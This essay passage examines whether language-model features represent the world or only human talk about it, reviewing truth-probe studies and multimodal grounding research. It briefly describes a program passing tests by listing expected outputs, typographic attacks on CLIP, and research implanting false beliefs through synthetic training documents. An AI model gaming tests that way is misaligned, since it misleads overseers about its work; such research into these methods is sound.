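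A defender can reply that raters may know about cats or look the answer up, so if cats had been different, the raters would usually have approved different answers. The truth about cats then helps explain why the state persisted. A child learning the word "cat" also depends on approval from parents, who sometimes mistake a fox for a cat, and the child still ends up thinking about cats. But the child, unlike a text-trained model, can also see the animal.

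Neander's rule favours the more distant candidate for a feature's content if responding to the nearer one was a means of responding to the distant one. In training, however, being right about cats is a means of gaining approval, and where the two conflict, training favours the approved answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accordingly holds that fine-tuning redirects features towards human beliefs. The developers, by contrast, collect ratings as a means of getting true answers. So the rule would favour the facts, as the reply needs, if the developers' purposes count, but that result is harder to get from the rewards alone.

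### Rewards that bypass opinion

Developers also train models on tasks that software can score, such as writing programs that pass tests or proofs that a proof checker accepts. The score doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the result. A correct proof would earn the reward even if most mathematicians wrongly thought the theorem was false. Such training can therefore select for something other than human approval.

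Training against tests or a proof checker also has a nearer target, which is passing the check. Tests cover only some inputs, so a program that lists the expected outputs can pass them without solving the problem. Passing a proof checker by accident is harder because it examines every step, but someone still has to state the theorem correctly.

Such a reward also doesn't connect the model to anything like a cat. A program's text, its input and the rules of the programming language usually determine what the program should do, much as the moves in Othello determine the board. A checker can therefore work from the symbols alone. No checker could tell from the gardener's sentence whether the animal was a fox.

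For the cat feature, the reward would have to depend on what happens to cats. Suppose a model recommends treatments for sick cats, and its reward depends on whether they recover. If popular advice about cats is wrong, a model that merely repeats it will get less reward. The causal chain from recovery to reward still has nearer links, such as a vet's records, but the raters' opinion of the advice no longer matters. In their summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe robot models whose training selects states because they help choose actions that succeed in the world.

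### Old features under new rewards

Even a reward that depends on cats might leave the cat feature as pretraining made it. Fine-tuning usually keeps a model fairly close to its earlier behaviour. A common version subtracts a penalty from the reward for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

A larger $\beta$ penalizes the model more for giving answers that it would have assigned low probability before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore keep most existing features and change how strongly the model uses them.

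A feature could still gain a new function without changing much. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that evolved for flying, but flying is no longer their function. Some philosophers therefore hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, that functions depend on *recent* selection, which includes removing harmful changes to an existing trait. Suppose fine-tuning on other subjects disturbs the cat feature, answers about cats get worse, and later training that rewards true answers restores it. The feature would then persist partly because it contributes to true answers, whatever first produced it.

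This holds only if fine-tuning includes questions that depend on the feature. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where the training emphasised factual accuracy. A model fine-tuned on questions about chemistry may have a cat feature that only pretraining favoured.

Rewarding true answers to questions about cats doesn't settle what the feature is about either. The feature would be active for both "cats thrive on milk" and "milk upsets many cats". Rewarding the true sentence may change how the feature connects with others without favouring one account of what it is about. A state that confused cats with foxes would make some answers false, so training would favour states that keep the two apart. But a model could earn the same reward by representing what people say about cats and correcting the popular mistakes before answering.

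Researchers could test part of this by damaging the cat feature in two copies of a model, then rewarding one copy for true answers and the other for popular answers, using questions whose popular answer is false. If both copies restored the same feature and differed only in its connections, the rewards would have selected different uses of the feature, and it would be hard to argue that they had also selected different contents for it.

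### Whose function is it?

If the developers' purposes decide what a feature is for, its content may seem to belong to them rather than to the model. Two readers raised versions of this objection in comments on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary. Wolfgang Stegemann argued that meaning enters from outside, through the people who write the text, set the training targets and interpret the output. Wojciech Kryszak compared the model to a PID controller, a feedback device that can hold an oven at a set temperature, for example. Engineers also tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour, and people judge the success in both cases.

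Using training to explain content may also be circular, because developers choose the rewards on purpose. Theories of content based on selection usually aim to explain how anything comes to be about anything, so they can't rely on a process that already involves thoughts and purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore says that the relevant selection has to be non-intentional.

Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid the circle by treating a model's states as *non-basic* representations, whose content depends partly on other things that already have content. A separate theory can explain how people's thoughts came to be about cats. They also distinguish how a state got its content from whether it has any. People bred hounds to follow scents, but a hound's response to a fox doesn't depend on how the breeder interprets it. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think content requires a mind or understanding,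 so they could accept that some of the controller's states represent temperature.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, develops the objection into a rival theory. On this theory, a system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and a component's function is whatever it does to contribute to that. The philosopher Clint Hurshman had argued that people's intentions can't give functions to the parts of an opaque neural network, because engineers have no beliefs about what those parts do. The abstract's reply uses the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted durable concrete, and the minerals contribute to that by forming plates.

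This theory avoids an awkward result of making content depend on training history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. The two models would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained model's states would represent nothing, because no training had selected them. If so, researchers could never determine a feature's content from the weights and activations alone. The abstract argues that people who study a model's internal states mostly want to explain how it performs its current tasks, which may differ from the tasks that shaped it.

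The drawback is that one feature can have several contents at once. Suppose a veterinary service uses a model to answer questions about cats, while a market researcher uses an identical copy to predict what people will say about cats. The gardener's sentence about the fox activates the cat feature in both copies, but the activation is a mistake only in the veterinary service's copy.

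## Tests where the facts and what people say differ

Experiments can distinguish a feature about cats from one about what people say about cats only where the facts differ from what people say. This happens in common errors, facts that have changed, fiction and documents written to mislead.

A cat feature can't be true or false by itself, so most of these experiments use whole sentences. Researchers look for a *truth direction*, a direction in the activations that separates true sentences from false ones. If a model registers whether a sentence about cats is true, and not only whether people would accept it, that is some reason to think that the cat feature contributing to it is about cats. But a supposed truth direction might track what people accept, or merely which wording is likely:

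| Sentence | True? | Do people accept it? | Likely wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is not in France" | no | no | yes |
| "Cats always land on their feet" | no | many do | yes |
| "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", after an unreported move to Kraków | no | yes | yes |
| "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" | not as history | yes, as part of the story | yes |
| "Cakes usually bake at 450°F", after training on false documents | no | only in those documents | yes, for that model |

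### Truth and likely wording

Given "The city of Paris is not in", a model tends to assign a high probability to "France", which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used such sentences to separate truth from likelihood in three sizes of LLaMA-2. For plain sentences about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model assigned to the sentence. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63. For sentences about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95 for the plain versions and −0.89 for the negated ones.

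To find a truth direction, they subtracted the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones:

$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate on the Spanish words. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. The models' activations therefore carry information about truth beyond how likely the wording is.

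Marks and Tegmark next added $\theta$ to the activations for false sentences and asked the model to label each sentence "TRUE" or "FALSE". If $D$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the size of the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

A score of 1 means the model accepted the false sentences as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the direction from city sentences and their negations to false sentences scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true sentences scored 0.97. A direction from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54. The tests used the plain Spanish sentences, where truth and likelihood almost coincide, so the interventions separate the two less well than the probes do.

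None of this separates truth from what people accept, because the facts tested, such as where Paris is, are undisputed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial sentences can't distinguish truth from being "commonly believed".

### Where truth directions fail

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) later found, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, that truth directions depend on the layer probed. They probed every layer of four models and scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one (0.5 is chance). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, however, the probes in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, meaning they nearly always ranked false sentences above true ones.

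A direction that tracked only the association between Paris and France would produce the same error. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar reversal in early layers and suggested "close association" as the explanation. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of sentence. A researcher who looked at a single layer could therefore find something like word association or something closer to truth, depending on the layer.

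Probes also did worse when the model had to work out intermediate results, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

Fiction is a harder case. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested five kinds of truth, including facts about the world and facts within stories. Probes trained on either of these two kinds worked well on the other, as measured by AUROC. This doesn't show that the direction tracks what people say rather than the facts, even though characters such as Frodo never existed. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe could put every sentence about Frodo on the false side and still rank the ones that fit the book higher. People also call such sentences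 true when they mean "true in the story", and what happens in the book is itself a fact about the world.

Ying and colleagues also tested conflicts between the facts and what a user wants to hear. In one test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected a false statement, and a true one counted as the lie. By these labels, a probe that followed the facts should score near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations should score near 1. The probes scored close to 0.55 on this test and on another in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user, so they followed neither the facts nor the user's expectations consistently.

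A probe trained on all the kinds of data together performed well on each, so a more general direction exists. But strengthening that direction made the model slightly less confident in correct answers, while strengthening directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident. The model may contain general information about truth without using it to answer.

Conversation can also reverse a truth direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions. After a prompt announcing "opposite day" and a few reversed answers, the probes classified false answers as factual. The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the training data, which should have made the probes less sensitive to the behaviour a prompt asks for. But when they replayed a conversation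 in which the model had seemed to endorse claims about chakras and called itself a god, the new direction still reversed for questions on those subjects, though it stayed roughly the same for basic science.

In a scripted argument between two copies of a model over whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect on it, so the direction doesn't simply follow whatever the preceding text contains. It seems closer to what the current speaker would present as true, which is different from both the facts and what people in general say.

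*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant sentences in the context noticeably moved a claim along these directions. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found that unfamiliar invented statements generally disturbed models' truth judgments more than familiar fiction did. Models have presumably read plenty of text that identifies familiar fiction as fiction.

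### Training on false documents

Developers can also create a conflict between facts and text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used one model to write news articles, textbook pages and other documents as if a false claim were true. For each claim, they then trained another model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. In one case, the documents put the usual temperature for baking a cake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

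The training changed more than answers to direct questions. Models used the false temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven, and it affected their estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance. They mostly kept to the false claims when a second model disputed those claims over four turns. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it.

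Slocum and colleagues then applied truth probes trained on general knowledge. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probes tended to classify the new claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Giving the model a persuasive prompt, without training it, had much the same effect on the probes, but the model's answers then changed when challenged. The probes' classifications can therefore reverse whether the change in the model is lasting or temporary.

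In a stricter test, the researchers trained a smaller model on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, then used a probe to look for any direction that could separate false claims from true ones on subjects not used to train the probe. The probe identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where it succeeded, the probe may have detected words expressing surprise rather than falsehood, because the synthetic documents contained more of these words than ordinary web text.

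In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to accept whatever claim appeared in a special part of the prompt. Each training document came with its own false claim. On simple questions about claims it had not seen in training, the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt 65% of the time after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model did so 9% of the time.

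They also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". In the original model, these terms were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained a true one, but in the new model they were about equally rare in both cases. Models trained on documents about a single false claim still registered other false claims as false, but became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones.

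These results have two readings. The model may represent the temperature at which cakes bake and now get it wrong, or it may represent what people write about baking and have correctly registered 40,000 new documents. Its false answer doesn't favour the second reading. Someone who grew up reading forged newspapers would have false beliefs about the world, not true beliefs about newspapers. A defender of distal content also expects the model to have states that can be wrong about cakes.

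The error spreads to oven code and maintenance budgets. This fits the first reading well, because those answers depend on how hot ovens get, but it also fits a model that predicts what people who bake at 450°F would say about their ovens. Knowing whether models distinguish the facts from what people believe about them would help decide between the readings.

### Facts and other people's beliefs

If a story says that a fox crossed the lawn and the gardener mistook it for a cat, a reader must keep the fact separate from the gardener's belief to predict what the gardener will do. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) draws on the *false-belief task* from psychology, which tests this ability in people. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave such stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Linear probes could read the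 character's belief separately from that of an all-knowing reader. Steering the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, including on tasks not used to train the probes.

The survey also reports that the encoding of the all-knowing view was fairly stable, while the encoding of other people's beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. This counts against the idea that a model has only one kind of state for whatever anybody says. In the story, though, the fox is there because the narrator says it is, so the model could be distinguishing two things in the text, the narrator's account and the gardener's belief.

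Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used questions whose correct answers don't depend on a story. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually still detect the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. So the models kept information about the correct answer even when they gave Bob's wrong one. But when most people would also give the correct answer, the result distinguishes the facts from Bob's mistakes but not from general opinion.

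### Canberra and Sydney

The experiment that Williams proposes makes a more direct comparison between two patterns: the actual capitals (Australia and Canberra) and the most common pairings in text (probably Australia and Sydney). It would have these steps:

1. Choose a layer and measure how closely its arrangement of countries and cities matches each pattern.
2. Adjust the activations to bring them closer to the actual capitals, and measure the change in the model's success.
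3. Starting again from the original activations, bring them closer to the most common pairings by a comparable amount, and measure the change again.
4. Weaken each match in the same way.

If the model relies on the actual capitals, strengthening that match should help more, and weakening it should do more harm, than the same changes to the match with common pairings. (What counts as success depends on how developers trained the model.)

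As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment. Chen and colleagues moved cities towards and away from their true coordinates, but they didn't compare this with moving them towards a pattern in text. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) includes 62 questions about capitals. In 42 of them, the wrong answer is the largest city in the country or state, such as Chicago for Illinois, whose capital is Springfield. Many of these 42 could serve as test cases for Williams's comparison.

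The closest experiment may be in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024). Earlier studies had found models naming Toronto instead of Ottawa as Canada's capital because "Toronto" appears so often with "Canada". Zhang, Li and Wu invented countries and cities and trained models on one of two kinds of text. The first stated each fact directly, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The second gave several cities temporary labels, such as colours, and identified the capital only by its label, so the country's name appeared equally often with the right city and the wrong ones.

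To see what each model had learned, they measured how much a "not" changed its prediction:

$$\text{negation ratio}=\frac{P(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{the capital of Andoria is})}{P(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{the capital of Andoria is not})}$$

A model that had learned only that the names go together would have a ratio close to 1. This is what they found after training on direct statements. After training on the indirect text, the ratio was well above 1. The difference also affected how well LLaMA 3 8B could use what it had learned:

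| Question | Direct statements | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Combining two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The two kinds of learning also depended on different parts of the model. Undoing the training in the middle layers removed the answers to simple questions that the model had learned from direct statements. The knowledge that supported reasoning depended on the lowest third of the layers. So a model can represent "Copperton is the capital of Andoria" separately from "these names go together", and researchers could in principle alter one without the other. But Andoria doesn't exist, so a model can learn the relation between a country and its capital from text that isn't about any real country.

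Several other studies show how strongly word frequency affects models' answers about capitals and other facts. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) put a false capital in the prompt, such as London for Poland. The model was more likely to give the capital it had memorised instead when the country or the false capital was common in its training text. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) damaged models and recorded which of 78 capitals they could still name. A capital's survival correlated at 0.34 to 0.55 with how often the country and capital appeared together, and at 0.56 to 0.78 with how often the capital's name appeared at all. *Rewriting History* (2025) added training passages in which the names in a fact appeared together, and the models became better at those facts.

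How often a fact appears in the training text clearly affects whether a model learns and keeps it, but that doesn't mean the resulting states are about frequency. People also forget capitals they rarely hear about, and their thoughts are still about the cities rather than how often they hear of them.

Williams's experiment probably doesn't separate the facts from what people say about them. "Sydney" may be the city that people mention most with Australia, but most writers who complete the sentence "the capital of Australia is" presumably put "Canberra". If moving the activations towards Canberra helped more, this would rule out a model that relied only on which names appear together, but not one that relied on what people say the capital is. To rule out the second, the experiment would need questions that most people get wrong.

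### Telling an error from an accurate record of talk

Testing probes on common errors would fill the gap that Marks and Tegmark left. Researchers could train a truth probe on undisputed sentences and then apply it to popular mistakes such as "cats always land on their feet". If the probe classified them as false, the probe's direction would not be tracking majority opinion. It might still be tracking expert opinion, since experts have published corrections of many popular mistakes.

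A stricter test would use a model trained only on text written before a false claim was corrected. Suppose every writer at the time accepted the claim, but the observations they reported, taken together, counted against it. If the model's truth direction favoured the correct claim, neither popular nor expert opinion could explain the result. Someone who thinks the direction represents what people say would have to argue that it represents what people *would* say if they reasoned well from the evidence, which is hard to distinguish from representing the facts.

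Training on false documents could be more informative as well. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that when training texts conflict, models favour either the more frequent claim or the more trustworthy-looking source. Frequency is a good guide to what people say, while the reliability of sources matters more for finding out what is true. Researchers could vary the two separately and see which one moves the state that answers a question about baking:

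| Change to the training text | If the state is about baking | If it is about what people write |
|---|---|---|
| New documents reveal that the 450°F articles were forged, without giving the right temperature | moves away from 450°F | still registers the articles |
| The same number of articles report separate measurements instead of repeating one source | moves further towards 450°F | moves about as far |
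| Surveys show that most people think 450°F is right, while measurements show 350°F | follows the measurements | follows the surveys |

The second row uses the difference between neighbours who each looked into the garden and neighbours who repeated a single story. The forgery case may be the most useful, because it changes the evidence about baking while leaving the original articles in place. The model should still be able to report that many articles gave 450°F, so researchers would have to look for two states and change each separately. If changing one affected the model's baking instructions and changing the other affected only its account of the articles, the first would be a good candidate for a state about baking that the false documents had made wrong. If one state controlled both answers and did not change with the news of the forgery, the simpler explanation would be that the model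 had an accurate record of what people write.

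## What images and action add to training

In text-only training, every report of a cat comes from a person who may be mistaken, and a model can check that report only against other people's writing. A photograph of a fox, by contrast, shows a fox even if the gardener who saw it believes it was a cat.

### Two routes from one cat

Suppose that a multimodal model learns from a photograph of a cat and from a description by someone who saw the same cat. The causal chain now divides:

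```
       light → camera → pixels
     ↗                         ↘
cat                              activations
     ↘                         ↗
       perception → belief → text
```

An English sentence about a cat and its Spanish translation both come from somebody's thought about cats, which is a nearer source than the cat itself. In the diagram, that thought lies only on the route to the text, so the nearest source that the text shares with the pixels is the cat.

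The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar suggestion about people, which he called *triangulation*. A child says "cat" when a cat walks in, and a parent who also sees the cat approves. The child's word has many causes, including the light and the pattern on the child's retina, but the parent is responding to a different retinal pattern. Both are responding to the cat, where their lines of sight cross, so Davidson took the word to be about the cat.

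Davidson did not think a shared cause was enough for thought. He also required the two people to respond to each other. In training, a model gets text and an image that were both caused by the cat, but it doesn't interact with the writer or the camera, so training meets only part of Davidson's requirement.

The second route also makes agreement more informative. Suppose a cat visits on half the nights, the story going round the street about it is wrong on 10% of nights, and a camera's picture misleads on another 10%, independently. Two neighbours who accurately repeat the story always agree with each other, and they are right 90% of the time. The story and the picture agree less often, on 82% of nights, but when they do they are right with probability

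$$\frac{0.9\times0.9}{0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1}\approx 0.988$$

When a model trains on both images and text, its cat feature still depends on cats only through the pixels and text, so someone can always say that the feature is about that combination. Another candidate may be a simpler pattern that images and text share. Cats appear with sofas and food bowls in photographs, and the word "cat" appears near "sofa" and "bowl" in text. But the pattern exists in photographs mostly because cats do sit on sofas, so it is harder to dismiss as a fact about words.

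### How people get back into the chain

This argument depends on how the picture and the text came about. Many captions come from people who never saw the animal and simply describe the photograph in front of them. Stories often come with drawings. In these cases, the nearest shared source is something other than a cat:

| How the picture and text arose | Nearest shared source |
|---|---|
| An automatic camera photographs a cat, and a passer-by separately writes about it | the cat |
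| Someone writes a caption after seeing only the photograph | the photograph |
| An artist draws the cat in a story | the story |
| A gardener decides to photograph "the cat" and then captions the picture | the gardener's belief, as well as the animal |

The second row reintroduces a candidate that seemed hopeless for text-only models, that the feature is about pictures of cats rather than cats. A photograph of a porcelain cat would help to tell the two apart, since it shows something that looks like a cat but isn't one. Text about things that no photograph shows would also help. If the same feature is active on photographs and on "the Siamese is purring again", then "pictures of cats" does not describe well what its triggers share.

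In the last row, the gardener's belief affects which photograph exists, but not what it shows. People's choices therefore bias the collection towards what they find worth photographing, but their opinions don't determine the content of each picture. The content of drawings and computer-generated pictures can come from their makers' ideas, so a model could have a dragon feature that responds to both images and words.

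Training on captions can also reintroduce people's mistakes. Suppose that people who photograph foxes caption 30% of them "cat". A model that learns to write captions gets the lowest loss by giving "cat" a probability of 30% when shown a clear picture of a fox, so training rewards it for accurately estimating how often people make this mistake. For a model that learns to fill in hidden parts of photographs, the right prediction for a hidden tail depends on whether the animal is a fox, regardless of what people believe it is or call it. Someone could still say that this task concerns only how foxes look.

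### The sensorigraph

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* and their later summary of it, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that multimodality and *embodiment* (having a body) are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They think neither is necessary because fine-tuning for truth can give a text-only model internal states that are about the world. They also think neither is sufficient because a model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels.

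An earlier version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* supports the second claim with a thought experiment. In it, scientists invent the *sensorigraph*, a brain implant that perfectly records everything a person senses and every movement they make. Millions of people wear one from birth. The scientists then train a neural network, the S-model, to predict the next few seconds of a recording from what came before, much as a language model predicts the next token. Eventually the S-model can continue any recording so well that nobody can distinguish the continuation from a real human life.

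The S-model's state for the word "cat" would be richly linked to the sight of cats, the feel of fur and the movements of stroking. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this *sensorimotor grounding* and argue that it doesn't imply referential grounding. The S-model never touches a cat but learns, like a language model, from data that people produced through their own interactions with the world.

They accept that the recordings are closer to the world than text is, because sensory signals often mirror the structure of whatever caused them, while language does so only in limited ways. But they treat this as a difference of degree and place text-only models, models trained on captioned images and the S-model on a single scale.

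The shared-source argument suggests there is also a difference in structure. The recordings capture the sight, sound and feel of a cat together, without anyone having to describe it. If the wearer mistakes a fox for a cat at dusk, training rewards the S-model for predicting both that the wearer will say "cat" and that a fox's bushy tail will come into view when the animal turns round. Training would reward a text-only model for predicting the tail only if someone went on to write about it.

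None of this refutes Coelho Mollo and Millière, because they are asking whether the state is about anything in the world at all. For that they require a history of selection, which a shared source doesn't supply. But their conditions leave open whether a cat feature is about cats or about talk of cats, and photographs do help with that question. So images may be unnecessary for a feature to have content and still affect what that content is.

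### Neurons for pictures and words

The best-known early evidence comes from CLIP, a model that the AI company OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and training makes the vector for a picture more similar to the vector for its own caption than to those for other captions. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$, training raises

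$$P(\text{caption }i\mid\text{picture }i)=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a number that controls how sharply the model favours the best match. Training also raises the corresponding probability of picture $i$ given caption $i$.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's image network that respond to both pictures and written words with related meanings. They compared these with multimodal neurons in the human brain. OpenAI reported that most neurons in one version of CLIP were easy to interpret, and that each responded to several quite different examples of one idea.

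One of these neurons was for Spider-Man. Films show actors in costume, but no real Spider-Man exists for them to resemble, and people invented both his name and his appearance. A neuron can therefore respond to both pictures and words without being about anything that exists outside human culture, so the dragon problem also arises in models trained on images.

CLIP also confused things with their labels. If someone put a sign saying "cat" on a fox, CLIP might classify the picture as a cat. Alec Radford, who developed the model, first noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that it used writing in pictures to classify them, Radford proposed using writing to mislead it. Chelsea Voss confirmed that such *typographic attacks* worked and also found examples "in the wild".

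A zoo visitor who sees only a bush behind a sign saying "lynx" reasonably concludes that there is a lynx, but it would be strange to trust the sign if a penguin were in plain view. CLIP might do so because, in its training data, a picture of the word "cat" is likely to have a caption containing "cat". We would expect this mistake if the neuron responded to whatever people would caption "cat", but it could also come from a neuron that is about cats and has learned to give too much weight to signs.

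Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP a poor candidate for referential grounding, because training it to match pictures with captions doesn't give its states a function that depends on the world. This is a little hard to reconcile with their more tentative view that a model trained on game moves can represent the board. In both cases, training might favour states that track whatever underlies varied data. The claim about the board is safer because the moves completely determine the board, while a picture and its caption can both be misleading.

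### Giving a text model eyes

CLIP learned from pictures and words together, so it can't show what a model learns from text alone. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) instead connected GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained only on text, to an *image encoder*, a network that turns pictures into vectors. They froze the weights of both and used captioned pictures to train only a linear map from the encoder's vectors to inputs for GPT-J. They then had GPT-J caption new pictures.

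The encoders differed in how much language had shaped them. CLIP had learned from full captions and NFRN50 from category labels. BEIT had learned only by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The researchers tested them on about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and counted how often the caption named the right one:

| Image encoder | Language in its training | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|
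| CLIP | captions | 59% |
| NFRN50 | category labels | 43% |
| BEIT | none | 13% |
| Untrained NFRN50 | none | 0.4% |

BEIT scored only 13%, but its wrong captions tended to name animals similar to the one pictured. The two animals shared on average 62% of a list of properties such as having claws or stripes, compared with 59% for CLIP. BEIT's own vectors grouped animals by features such as flippers and habitat, and separated sea animals from the rest especially clearly. A linear map was enough to carry this sort of information from BEIT to GPT-J, even though BEIT had been trained without text and GPT-J without images.

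Some of the success comes from the map itself, which has about 4.2 million adjustable weights for BEIT and learned from captions. The result with the untrained encoder shows that the map and GPT-J need useful visual information to succeed, but not how much of the match existed before anyone trained the map. The visual information that reached GPT-J was also limited. Given four worked examples, GPT-J correctly answered 31.7% of questions about pictures when it received input from BEIT, compared with 37.0% when it received no picture.

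Adding language to the encoder's training made a large difference. After BEIT learned to classify pictures by category, its score on one captioning test rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. Merullo and colleagues suggest that picture-only training gives a model little reason to separate animals that look alike but have different names. Photographs may therefore help with distality, because they depend on the animal without passing through anyone's beliefs, while names may help with breadth, because they separate "cat" from "small furry animal". Language may matter less for newer encoders. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that visual representations learned without language now match those learned with it.

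*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the map between BEIT and GPT-J translates pictures into words before GPT-J processes them. This would help locate where in the combined system a picture of a horse becomes something to do with horses. The tokens nearest to the map's output scored 19.17 for how well they described the picture, almost the same as the 19.22 for random vectors, while GPT-J's finished captions scored 23.62. The map's output was therefore not a list of recognisable words.

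The translation happened inside GPT-J. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activity by how much a small change in it would affect the main noun in the caption:

$$g=Z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the neuron's input signal and $y$ is the model's score for the noun. One high-scoring neuron was active on the parts of pictures that showed horses, and it made words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely. When the researchers switched off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of those they considered, the probability of the noun fell by 80% on average. Switching off 6,400 randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect.

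Schwettmann and colleagues compare the experiment with William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke about whether a blind person who knew objects by touch would recognise them on first seeing them. A 2011 study found that people who had undergone sight-restoring surgery could not do this immediately but learned to within days. GPT-J also needed some training to connect it with pictures, but that training did not change its own neurons, which had been trained only on text.

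So a neuron shaped by text alone can respond to the right part of a photograph, which is evidence that it isn't tied to a particular string of letters in the input. This doesn't show that the neuron is about horses, because the researchers chose neurons for their effect on the word in the caption, and a neuron that only promoted the word "horse" would also have qualified. The bridge feature is stronger evidence in this respect, because it responded to pictures of the bridge without anyone selecting it for the words it produced. If content depends on training history, the pictures also can't have changed what the neuron is about, since GPT-J's weights never changed.

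### When a picture and a text disagree

If a feature is about the animal, then a picture and a description are two pieces of evidence about the same thing, and the model should rely more on whichever is more reliable. People combine their senses in roughly this way. When two cues have independent errors with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, an ideal observer gives the first a weight of

$$w_1=\frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

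A blurred photograph should count for less than a sharp one. Xie and Alanwar gave conflicting cues to six models that accept images and text. When the reliability of the cues changed, the models shifted their weighting in the right direction, but only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would. Many answers copied the text.

The shift is some evidence that these models treat pictures and words as being about the same subject. The copying suggests that they often answer from the text alone. Xie and Alanwar cite other studies with similar results, in which image models often answer questions without using the image and audio models answer questions about a voice from a transcript of what it says. CLIP's trouble with labels was an early example of this wider tendency. Training on photographs gives a model information about the animal that doesn't come through human belief, but the model may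 still rely on what people have written.

Text can also supply much of what one might expect only sight to provide. People born blind learn from language what animals look like, and Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's knowledge mostly agrees with sighted people's, with colour the main exception. Despite these gaps, blind people's thoughts about cats are about cats. So if a text-only model has less information about how cats look than a multimodal one, that alone doesn't show that its cat feature is about something else.

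### Training on what happens

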